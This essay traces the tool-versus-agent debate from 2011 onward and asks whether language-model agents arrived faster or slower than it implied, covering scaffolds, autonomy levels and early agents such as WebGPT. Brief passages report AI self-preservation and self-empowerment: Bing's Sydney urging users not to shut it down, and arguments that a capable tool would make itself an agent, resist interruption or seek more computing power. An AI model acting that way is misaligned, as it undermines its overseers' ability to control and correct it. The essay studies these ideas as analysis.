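# Did language-model agents arrive faster or slower than the tool-versus-agent debate implied?

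## What an agent is, and what it means for one to arrive

The tool-versus-agent debate, which began in 2011, was about what form advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would take. One side argued that a very capable AI could work as a tool, which works out an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. The other side doubted that such a system would stay a tool for long. It expected agents, which take actions themselves, see the results and continue towards a goal with little or no human approval at each step. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached the public as tools in November 2022. By 2026 they were also working as agents, doing long computer and coding tasks by themselves.

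Whether agents arrived faster or slower than the debate implied depends first on what "arrived" means. It could mean that somebody had tried to build an agent, that a company was offering one to the public, that one worked nearly every time, or that people had given one real work to do. These events can happen well over a year apart.

### Tool and agent

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the usual statement of the distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that tools should be the default picture of such AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the part on tools and agents.

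Karnofsky described tools and agents with two instructions each. The first, which they share, is to calculate from the available data which action, A, would maximise some chosen quantity. The tool's second instruction is to summarise the calculation for a person, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. The agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A". The two systems can therefore be equally intelligent, since they differ only in what happens to the result.

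Google Maps was the main example of a tool. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can print that route, send it to a phone, or change the settings to get a different one. Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn had argued over the same example by email the year before (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), when Karnofsky pointed out that "Google Maps doesn't drive your car". A self-driving car could run the same route calculation and then steer itself along the route.

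The lists need some adjusting to fit language models. "Execute Action A" describes a single act, but a language-model agent acts many times and reads the result each time, so the definition at the top includes continuing towards a goal. Karnofsky allowed a tool to collect extra data through a small, safe set of actions fixed beforehand, such as queries to a Google service. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is therefore still a tool. Current practice is similar. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, counted a system as an agent only if it could change things on a computer as well as read them.

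### How a program that writes text can act

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Given some text, it produces a likely next piece, then the piece after that. Companies train it further to make it useful. OpenAI (2022) explained at ChatGPT's launch that human trainers wrote example conversations and ranked alternative replies, and that the company then trained the model to produce the kind of reply that ranked well.

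All this produces more text, which does nothing until somebody reads it or some software acts on it. In one of the sample conversations in the launch post, ChatGPT is very nearly a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A user pastes in some faulty code. ChatGPT asks for more context and, after the user's next message, suggests a line to add. The user then has to add the line, run the program and report back.

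A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. For somebody who wants a trip to Lisbon, it might work like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, together with a description of each tool (a flight search, say, and a web browser) and the format for calling it.
2. The model writes a request in that format, for example a search for flights from Boston on 3 May.
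3. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the search and adds the result to the text.
4. The scaffold sends the longer text back to the model, which writes its next request.

The cycle repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. In the simplest case, the memory is just the growing text. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just "LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The guide distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance and the model only fills in the steps. For example, a booking workflow always searches flights, then hotels, then pays, while an agent that finds no seat on Friday can try Thursday or look for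 a train.

Agentization means turning a language model that answers questions into an agent, by added software, by training, or both. The word goes back to the spring of 2023, when a forum post, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, used "agentized" for models running inside software loops. Programmers had built those loops in days around an existing model, whereas training takes longer. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described teaching a model general computer skills: looking at a screen, moving a cursor, clicking and typing. That model still needed software to turn its output into real clicks, so the release combined training with added software.

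### How much approval makes a tool

The boundary between agents and other systems isn't sharp. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys how researchers test for an agent and finds no standard definition of the word. It treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

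They also compare the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. The choice of definition affects the date we give for the arrival of agents. "Accomplish" implies success, so a loop that runs for an hour and achieves nothing is hardly an agent under OpenAI's definition, but it qualifies under Anthropic's.

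The dimension that matters most for the tool-agent line is how much a person has to approve. Engineers have graded this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for controlling undersea equipment from a distance, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. Booking a trip shows the range:

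1. The person does all the booking. Google's AI Mode handles flights in this way. As Byers (2026), in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, describes it, the system shows options with current prices, and the traveller buys the ticket from the airline or a booking site.
2. The person confirms every step. For hotels, the same service can take the booking through to the end, but the traveller picks the room, reviews details such as the cancellation policy and pays.
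3. The person steps in only for sensitive steps. Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales* reports that a ChatGPT agent can search, filter and book travel by itself, but has the user take over for payment.
4. The person approves nothing after the first request. Staufer and colleagues put Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, at or near this end. Once a user has sent a request, Comet proceeds without the approval gates that ChatGPT's agent has.

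By the definition used here, a system that needs confirmation for every step is a tool, and one that pauses only at payment is an agent. But the same product can be either. Staufer and colleagues note that the ChatGPT interface does everything from answering questions to acting autonomously on websites, so users may not foresee which request will trigger a real transaction.

Products have not climbed this list in any orderly way as models have improved. The description of Comet dates from the end of 2025, and Google's more cautious hotel booking came out eight months later. One explanation, given in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can instruct a strong model to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on simple jobs. A request for approval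 at the checkout is therefore poor evidence of what the model could do without it, and the absence of a request is no evidence that the model does the job well.

### Four senses of "arrived"

Agents arrive in the earliest and loosest sense when somebody first connects a model to tools and sets it to work on a goal, whether or not it succeeds. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, the autonomous loops that became popular in the spring of 2023, easily meet this standard. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* expressed excitement about them but still called them "pretty limited and error-prone".

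An agent has arrived as a public product when a company offers it to outsiders. Anthropic released its computer-using model to developers on 22 October 2024 and described it as the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to offer computer use in public beta. The date when such products became common is less precise. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 24 came out or gained major agent features during 2024 and 2025.

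Reliable performance means that an agent completes a given kind of task nearly every time. Anthropic's October 2024 product fell far short of that, and the company itself called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks, using only screenshots, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. It scored 46.0% on the airline part of TAU-bench, a test of tool use.

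To say when agents became reliable, we have to specify the task, the pass rate, and how much human help is allowed. Feng and colleagues propose a procedure that separates these. The evaluator fixes the pass rate and lets the agent try alone. If the agent falls short, the evaluator adds human involvement in stages, beginning with simple approvals and rejections, until it passes. The agent's level of autonomy is the least involvement it needs to pass. Repeating a test like this on successive models could show when an agent stopped needing a human for a task such as changing flights. Most published results include only the unaided pass rate.

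For an employer or a customer, an agent has arrived in the sense that matters most when people hand over real work to it, letting it do what they would otherwise do themselves and relying on the result. Karnofsky's 2012 text suggests that developers could remove particular steps of human review, one domain at a time, "after it has become clear that these steps work as intended". He was writing about letting a tool gather its own data, but establishing reliability before handing over the work is sensible for any task.

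In practice, people may hand over work early if mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. They may also be unable to hand it over, however good the agent is, because someone else can refuse. Booking.com launched its own agent for trips, concert tickets and restaurants in September 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). Six weeks later, Campbell (2026), in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, reported that United saw security risks in such agents and thought they might break federal transport and aviation rules. United could therefore block a traveller's agent that is capable of buying a ticket.

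### The tool-to-agent gap

The tool-to-agent gap is the time between a model being able to advise on a kind of task and a model being able to carry it out. Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about something very close to this in 2011. Tallinn argued that a system which only answers questions is unstable, since anyone could connect it to a "trivial" master program that asks for the best next action, performs it and asks again. Such a program is essentially a scaffold. If an agent needs nothing more, the gap is about as long as it takes to write the code. Karnofsky replied that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was making two separate claims, one about engineering and one about demand, and the gap could be long if either is true.

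The faulty code in the ChatGPT launch post suggests a way to measure the gap between advising and acting. In November 2022, a model could advise on that kind of problem. The gap closes when a model can make the fix itself, run the program, read the error and keep going until the program works. A fair comparison requires the same standard of reliability for both. OpenAI warned at the launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers, so it would be odd to count advice that was often wrong but require action to be nearly always right.

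The starting point is also debatable. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) dates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT to 30 November 2022, but the model series it was built on had finished training early that year. A test of what people expected in 2011 has to count from 2011.

| Counting from | To the first popular autonomous loops (spring 2023) | To the first computer-use model from a leading laboratory (22 October 2024) |
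|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Tallinn's first conversation, 10 May 2011 | about 12 years | almost 13½ years |
| End of training of the GPT-3.5 series, early 2022 | a little over a year | more than two and a half years |
| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | a few months | just under two years |

The left column dates arrival by the first attempt, and the right column dates it by a public product. There are no columns for when agents perform reliably or when people hand over real work to them, because those dates vary by kind of task.

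## 2011 to 2019: what the arguments implied about speed

The people who argued about tools and agents in the 2010s seldom gave dates. Most of them were worried about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, which did not exist. They wanted to know whether AGI would have to act in the world or could simply advise. They treated the number of years that might separate AI that advises from AI that acts as a side issue.

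Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, came closest to giving a date. In June 2011 Tallinn put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10% or more, and Karnofsky replied that this didn't sound unreasonable. Karnofsky explained that by calling AGI far off he meant far in technology more than in years, with many useful narrow systems coming first. The two men roughly agreed on timing but disagreed about what would arrive. An estimate of "at least 10%" by 2031 is too loose to test.

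The texts describe whether tools or agents come first and what drives the change from one to the other. Readers can usually infer from this how long the tool-to-agent gap should last, though the authors rarely made that inference themselves.

### Karnofsky and Tallinn: who connects the loop, and when

In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky expected tools to come before agents, mainly because practically all software up to 2012 could run as a tool and usually did. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system has to list possible actions and score them before it carries one out. If programmers can separate those steps, they can leave out the last one.

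Karnofsky's argument implied that agents would arrive when people chose to build them. In the 2011 emails, he wrote that software stays advisory unless people connect it to something that acts, and that they hold off "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". His 2012 suggestion that developers could drop human review piece by piece follows the same principle. He did not estimate how long the wait would be, but his argument implied that it would last until people gained that confidence, which could take months for sorting files and decades for surgery.

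Tallinn thought a self-improving program was more likely to come first than a purely advisory one, because developers would use early versions to help build later ones. If an advisory system did come first, anyone could add his simple "master" loop to it. He argued that if several groups had such systems, each would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to cut the time its system spent waiting for the next human interaction, which would push them to add the loop.

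Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but doubted it would matter. He expected that the first group to switch on such a system would gain a decisive lead, perhaps of a week, and could then keep the system in advisory mode without falling behind. His argument for a slow handover therefore depends partly on there being one clear leader. If several companies are about equally strong, Tallinn's argument looks better.

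Tallinn and Karnofsky came close to the question of reliability once. Tallinn asked whether adding the loop would be trivial, and Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He pointed out that a program that could only send packets of data might not accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. Getting something done with a loop could therefore take much longer to achieve than writing one, but neither man pursued this. Tallinn soon proposed that they define their imaginary system as one that did every intellectual task better than the best human teams. This definition assumes that a loop around the system would work from the first day. The argument therefore doesn't establish whether a loop around a weaker system, which is just as easy to write, would finish the job.

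Near the end, Tallinn tried to put a number on Karnofsky's position. He understood Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be an advisory system without side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability under 10%, and probably under 1%. Karnofsky thought they differed more about how people would use AI than about computer science. This seems right, and neither had much evidence about what AI's buyers and owners would do.

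Early readers mostly sided with Tallinn. One commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 text listed driverless cars, trading algorithms and autopilots, and concluded that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long". Another reasoned that the technology for a tool AGI would also serve for an agent AGI, and that demand for agents already existed, which implies almost no gap between the arrival of tools and agents.

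### Yudkowsky: people cost too much to keep

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) summarizes the reply's two main points as that tool AI is hard to build and that it is not obviously the way AGI should or will develop. Most of the reply was about safety, and the part relevant to speed was about ordinary software.

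Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's generalisation from Google Maps with counterexamples. Computers move data around in memory without the user's approval, cars adjust the fuel mix without the driver's input, and factory robots work without a person approving each movement. He argued that people overestimate how much software relies on human advice because the software that does is the software they see. In most cases, he thought, getting a person's advice takes too much effort or adds too little. He expected to find people in the loop mainly where a machine couldn't yet do part of the job, as in theorem proving, where a mathematician suggests a route and the program follows it.

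This implies a different schedule from Karnofsky's. The gap lasts as long as the person contributes enough to justify involving them, and it can close quickly once the machine can do that part itself. The examples are weak evidence about how soon that happens. Engineers had fully specified what a fuel-injection system must do and tested it for years before anyone drove the car. Such cases show that people don't supervise machines that already work, but not how long a machine takes to reach that point.

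Yudkowsky also doubted that approval would achieve much. If a system proposed a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, people might have no way to check. Under Karnofsky's plan of dropping reviews one at a time, people would find it easy to give up a review that caught nothing, but a long record of such reviews would be poor evidence that the system was right.

### Armstrong and Bostrom: agency without a launch date

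Karnofsky, Tallinn and Yudkowsky all assumed that people would decide when to turn a tool into an agent. Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described ways the tool itself might cause this change.

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong considers someone who asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the work than the person's other resources. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and that the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes. Armstrong added that the plan might turn the AI into an agent only as a side effect, or might arrange for people to consult the tool often and always take its advice.

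The implied gap between tool and agent shrinks as the system's ability grows. A mediocre system would be wrong to recommend itself as an agent, while a brilliant one would do so straight away, leaving only the time its owner needs to agree. Like Tallinn's loop, this assumes that the AI would succeed as an agent. One commenter asked whether tools would change bit by bit, after some particular invention, or in a single jump. The reply was that the question was complicated and the argument didn't depend on it. Another commenter wondered how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", which would mean a slow drift with no clear arrival date.

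Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes two relevant arguments, both quoted at length in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One is that tools could replace agents only if they had very powerful internal methods for finding solutions, including ways to plan the search itself. A program that plans its own search might look for more computing power or try to prevent interruptions. Agent-like behaviour could then appear as an "unplanned consequence", and Bostrom thought it would be better to design the system openly as an agent from the start. If he was right, there would be no delay between sufficiently capable tools and agents, because tools that capable would already behave like agents.

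The other argument, an economic one, is that a modern economy has far too many kinds of task for anyone to write a special program for each, and the tasks would change before the programs were finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. This is a good argument for general systems, but a general system need not be an agent. A chatbot that can discuss tax law, poetry and plumbing has much of the breadth that Bostrom described, but it leaves its user to carry out the tasks.

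### Gwern's economic claim

Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer, made the fullest case for agents in a 2016 essay. Gwern has revised the essay since, and it now includes remarks on much later models such as GPT-4. It claims that agents will win economically and that they will become more intelligent, and either claim could be true without the other. The economic claim has four steps.

1. People want results. They have no use for excellent directions except to get to the place they are going.
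2. A person who must approve each step limits how fast the whole process can run.
3. As the AI improves, the person corrects fewer of its mistakes and adds more of their own, until they make the result worse.
4. In a competitive market or a war, those who remove the person beat those who don't.

Gwern concludes that buyers will systematically prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse".

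The limit on speed comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. The same rule shows why the pressure to remove people grows as an AI gets faster, even if it gets no more accurate. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a job and a person spends one hour checking it. Dropping the check saves a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, its part takes 54 minutes and the check still takes an hour, so dropping the check saves more than half the time.

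Gwern's best example of the person's declining value is advanced chess, in which each player is a human with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, they left more of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. That shift took roughly a decade, and it is the only gap in any of these arguments that has a length in years. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the figure may not carry over to messier work.

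The words "considerably worse" are the nearest the economic claim comes to a standard of reliability, and the standard is low. Gwern allows that it may pay to replace a person with an AI that is inferior in many ways but cheaper or faster. There is no formula in the essay, but the condition is easy to write. Let *u* be the share of tasks that go wrong without a human check, *r* the share that go wrong with one, *L* the loss from each failure and *c* the cost of the check. It pays to drop the check when

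(*u* − *r*) × *L* < *c*.

Suppose an agent fails on 4% of tasks unsupervised and 1% supervised, and each check costs 5 dollars. If a failure costs 100 dollars, the check prevents 3 dollars of losses per task and is not worth its price. If a failure costs 1,000 dollars, the check prevents 30 dollars of losses per task and is worth keeping. The same agent would get real work in one business and none in the other, even with the same error rate.

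The arguments therefore imply that agents should take over quickly where mistakes do little harm and slowly where they do a lot. One of Gwern's own examples, YouTube's recommendation system, fits this because a bad recommendation wastes only a few seconds of a viewer's time. YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to account for how each recommendation affected later viewing. The lead researcher called it "The largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years".

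Gwern also lists factors that may slow or stop the adoption of agents, including regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters such as somebody hacking a whole fleet of drones. But the pressure to adopt agents, Gwern writes, will always be there. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a supporter can attribute almost any delay to these factors.

### Gwern's claim about intelligence

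The argument that agents will also be more intelligent starts from an agent's ability to choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The best possible agent must therefore be at least as good as the best possible tool. According to Gwern, this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. Even then, the argument compares only the best possible systems of each kind, so we can't use it to predict which kind will be better in a given year.

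The rest of the argument is that the agent should be strictly better, mainly because it can choose what to learn from. Gwern cites a result from a survey of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the program picks its own examples. On a toy problem, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose a program has to find the pass mark of an exam by asking whether particular scores passed. With randomly chosen scores, it needs about 100 answers to locate the mark to within 1% of the scale. If it can choose, it asks about the middle of the range, discards half, and repeats, which takes about seven answers. For an accuracy of 0.1%, it needs about 1,000 answers with random scores and ten with chosen ones.

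A program that acts also encounters situations missing from records of human behaviour. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it a kind of tool. It then played against itself, which Gwern credits with taking it from professional to superhuman strength. Programs trained only on human games could fail badly against strategies so poor that no human in the records had tried them.

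Karnofsky had raised a difficulty with this in 2011, five years before the essay. He told Tallinn that a program can learn chess by trial and error because people fully understand the rules and can simulate the game. General intelligence would seem to need a perfect simulation of the real world, which he thought infeasible. Although neither author drew this conclusion at the time, together the two arguments suggest that agents should improve fastest on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can check automatically, such as code that must pass tests. A program can practise those easily, as AlphaGo practised Go.

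Some of Gwern's evidence also has little to do with agents as most people use the word. One example is attention, a technique that lets a neural network select which parts of its input to weight most heavily. Gwern counts that selection as a kind of action. Attention greatly improved language models, but ChatGPT was built on it and was still a tool, since its user decided what to do with the answers.

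The claim about intelligence implies a slower arrival of agents than the economic one does. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and admits that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. The advantage of agents appears in the long run and probably grows with bigger computers and harder tasks. This is consistent with tools leading for years before agents overtake them, but it doesn't indicate when that would happen.

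### Drexler: services first

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) was the most detailed defence of the tool side since Karnofsky's. Drexler proposed that advanced AI would come as a growing collection of services, such as translation, design and driving, and eventually the development of new services. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. Earlier writing had instead described an AGI agent, a single system that rewrites itself and pursues broad goals in the world.

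Drexler's services include agents, so Gwern's essay oversimplifies a little when it links to the report with a note that it argues for the economic victory of narrow tool AI. Drexler described agents as "a class of service-providing products" and had no objection to one that drives a car or does some other bounded job. He claimed that very capable services would, or readily could, come before very capable general agents. He saw no compelling practical reason to build such general agents, but he thought people probably would eventually unless someone stopped them.

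In several parts of the report, Drexler answered the argument that people are too slow to keep involved. He distinguished between taking part in a process, setting its goals and monitoring it, and argued that only taking part has to slow the process down. He made this argument about basic AI research, and expected people to stay heavily involved in developing products that affect the world directly. He also thought that asking for human advice would often be economical. A system could learn to predict when people would be concerned, and ask only when it was unsure of their approval. If thousands of copies shared what they learned, one person's answer would serve them all. This would reduce the effort of checking, so under the condition above, it would be worth keeping people involved for longer.

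He argued that people would hand over tactical decisions more readily than strategic ones. Speed matters in missile defence and financial trading, so competition would push people to give machines control. Strategic planning leaves time to think, and an AI that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options to senior people, who would probably want to keep their authority. This implies a short delay before people hand over bounded, urgent jobs and a long, perhaps indefinite, one for broad and important jobs.

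The replies mostly doubted that the order would hold for long. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the report in a January 2019 post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, and described its core idea as predicting the path to general intelligence from the way AI progresses now. In the discussion that followed, one objection was that once services were good enough, somebody could assemble them into a general agent or use them to help design one. Someone answered on Drexler's behalf that nobody would need to, because services could do anything an AGI could, but did not believe this answer and thought unified agents seemed to work better. Another participant found Drexler's model plausible for the early steps towards AGI but less so for the later, more worrying period. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, had talked with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive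 AI Services* (2019) he called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

In a 2023 follow-up, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that under his model, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He disagreed with Gwern mainly about what would come first and what people would want, and much less about how hard agents would be to build.

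### Would agents that came quickly also be reliable?

The agent side's arguments do not support a prediction that good agents would follow quickly once good tools existed. Tallinn and Armstrong assumed an AI capable enough to succeed as an agent. If anything, Gwern's economic claim suggests that people would adopt agents before they were good, because stronger competition leads people to hand over work earlier to a system that still makes mistakes. The claim about intelligence does offer a way that agents could become reliable, by acting, failing and learning from the failures. But it doesn't imply how fast this would happen, and the learning depends on having a setting where failures do little harm.

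Before 2020, Drexler was the most explicit about reliability. He listed it among the things buyers of an AI service care about, along with scope, quality, and the time, cost and effort of getting the service. He also argued that building systems from separate, well-tested components would make them more dependable. That is a reason to expect reliable services, and perhaps to expect narrow agents to become reliable before general ones, but it isn't a forecast that reliability would take longer to achieve than ability.

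The most relevant passage in Gwern is a footnote about programs that learn by copying people. Such a program may make a small mistake and end up in a situation that no person would have got into, where it has no examples to copy and so makes more mistakes. Gwern cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell in which the resulting loss grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long could produce a hundred times the loss. Gwern used this as an argument against tools, because agents would meet such situations in training and learn to recover. But language models learned mostly by predicting human text, so when people ran them in loops, the resulting agents had the weakness that Gwern had attributed to tools.

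Karnofsky came closest to predicting a delay, since he expected people to wait for evidence before handing over control. But he had evidence of safety in mind, and a safe agent can still fail at tasks such as booking a flight. None of these authors predicted that agents would spend years able to do a task sometimes but not nearly every time.

The table sets out what each view implies. The gaps and the evidence against each view are inferences from the arguments.

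| Author | Order | Driving force | Implied tool-to-agent gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Tools first | Growing confidence that acting is safe | Long, and different in each domain | People hand over open-ended work before they have good evidence of safety |
| Tallinn | Probably a self-improving agent first; a tool would be unstable | Competition, and the ease of adding a loop | About as long as it takes to write the loop | Loops around very capable models keep failing |
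| Yudkowsky | Depends on the task | The cost of human advice | Lasts until the person adds too little to justify the cost | People stay in the loop where they plainly add nothing |
| Armstrong, *Tools want to become agents* | Tools first | The tool's own best plan | Shrinks as the tool gets smarter | Very capable planners gain nothing from acting themselves |
| Bostrom | Agency appears inside a strong enough tool | Powerful internal search | None, above some level of ability | Very capable tools show no agent-like behaviour |
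| Gwern, economic claim | Agents replace tools | Speed, price and competition | Short where errors are cheap, long where they are costly | Buyers prefer advice even where agents are nearly as good and the law allows them |
| Gwern, intelligence claim | Tools may lead at first | Learning from chosen data and from action | Unspecified; ends as computing power grows | Training on their own actions does not improve the best models |
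| Drexler | Broad services before general agents | Demand for particular services | Short for bounded, urgent jobs; long for strategy | General agents arrive before broad services, or leaders hand strategy to AI |

### How commentators scored the debate in 2023

In April 2023, just over four months after ChatGPT's release, West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone could now judge the predictions. Models then contained a great deal of knowledge but did very little unless prompted, which seemed to support Karnofsky's view.

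JP Addison thought that both sides had been "fairly wrong". AI had become more general than the tool side expected, but also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had assumed that such general ability would require agency. It is a fair point against the claim that intelligence and agency go together, at least at the level of GPT-4. Addison was tempted to call the debate a draw, but still thought that AI would probably become more agentic.

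Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to the phrase "extremely non-agentic". He pointed to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down. Addison replied that the standard should be what one would expect of an AI that could pass a law school entrance test. By that standard GPT-4 was disappointing, because testers at ARC Evals, a group that checks models for dangerous abilities, had needed to "coax and prod" it into showing rudimentary agency.

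A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* reached a different verdict from Addison's. The commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Both verdicts could be right, since Addison was judging how the models behaved and the commenter was judging what people were trying to do with them. By then people had tried to build agents, but the agents did not work well.

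Another LessWrong commenter went further, and doubted that anyone could deny that a language model in a robot body was only a few small technical steps away. If asked to fill a cauldron, the commenter wrote, it would "just do it", using common sense and without flooding the room. The commenter made a good point that such models understand what people mean, but didn't allow for any gap between understanding an instruction, which a tool can do, and carrying it out.

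Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, gave the clearest test in West's thread. He thought AI was heading by default towards the sort of agents that the Singularity Institute had worried about. He would count himself "very wrong" if the most advanced systems five years later, in April 2028, were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to keep learning as they went, unless this was because people had coordinated to slow things down. The test does not measure how often agents successfully complete a long series of actions.

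## 2020 to 2023: the first language-model agents and why they failed

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside programmers use GPT-3, a large language model, over the internet. Like other language models, GPT-3 had learned by predicting text, and nobody had trained it to take actions. It could translate, answer questions, write short programs and imitate many styles of prose, although nobody had trained it separately for any of these tasks.

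Predicting text can teach a model a lot because the next words usually depend on what the text is about. A model that has to predict the last line of a worked sum will do better if it can do the sum. In a May 2023 post, *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak imagined giving a future model a year's physics papers and asking it to predict the next one. To do this well, the model would have to be good at physics.

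GPT-3 did not fit neatly into either side of the earlier debate. It was as passive as Karnofsky's tools, but its breadth came from one model, not from the many separate services Drexler had expected. Gwern had argued that agents would become more intelligent because they could choose what to learn from. GPT-3 learned from a fixed set of human writing, yet no agent of the time could do nearly as wide a range of tasks.

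### Barak and Gwern on where the ability comes from

Barak compared such models to a forklift. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, so it makes sense to measure the strength of the driver and the machine together. Similarly, a person can direct a language model and use its intelligence, and so can an AI agent built on top of the model.

In the comments, Barak applied this to Gwern's essay. Barak disagreed with the essay about where an agent's intelligence would come from, but didn't dispute that people would build agents or that agents would be useful. Barak thought the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computing in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, and the extra training and instructions that made it an agent would account for the rest. Learning from action is too slow to supply most of the intelligence, because a model can't take 3.6 trillion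 training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

A single system taking one action per second would need about 114,000 years to take 3.6 trillion actions, but a million copies working at once would need about six weeks. Barak's argument is therefore strong where results come slowly or mistakes cost money, and weaker where a computer can run and check many attempts at once.

In a separate discussion, a forum user told Gwern they had been almost convinced that tools would become agents, until language models seemed to show very little agency. Gwern replied that the models had plenty, since they had learned from the writing of people with goals and would produce plans without being asked. Gwern added that within weeks of GPT-3's release, somebody had connected it to a command line, a text window for controlling a computer, and tried to make it autonomous. The forum user answered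 that models use the tools people give them but show no drive to change the world.

Barak and Gwern could both be right, since Barak was explaining where the ability comes from and Gwern was describing what people do with it. Together, their arguments imply that attempts at agents should come quickly, because the part that needs the most computing already exists and somebody will always want to add the rest. Their arguments don't cover how long it takes to get the rest right, which can be the hard part even if it uses a thousandth of the computing.

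### Choosing from a list of actions

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser in *WebGPT*. At each step, the model received a summary of the question, the current page and a few other details, then issued one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software carried out the command and returned an updated summary. After at most 100 actions, the model wrote an answer supported by the passages it had quoted.

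GPT-3 couldn't use this browser at first because it hadn't learned the commands. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people and trained the model to imitate them. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and OpenAI used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model ranked highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

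WebGPT was still a tool by the definition used here. It gathered information through a small, fixed set of harmless actions, as Karnofsky had allowed, and then gave a person an answer. Its most effective technique, writing 64 answers and keeping one, is less suited to actions such as booking flights, because a program can't simply discard the 63 bookings it doesn't want.

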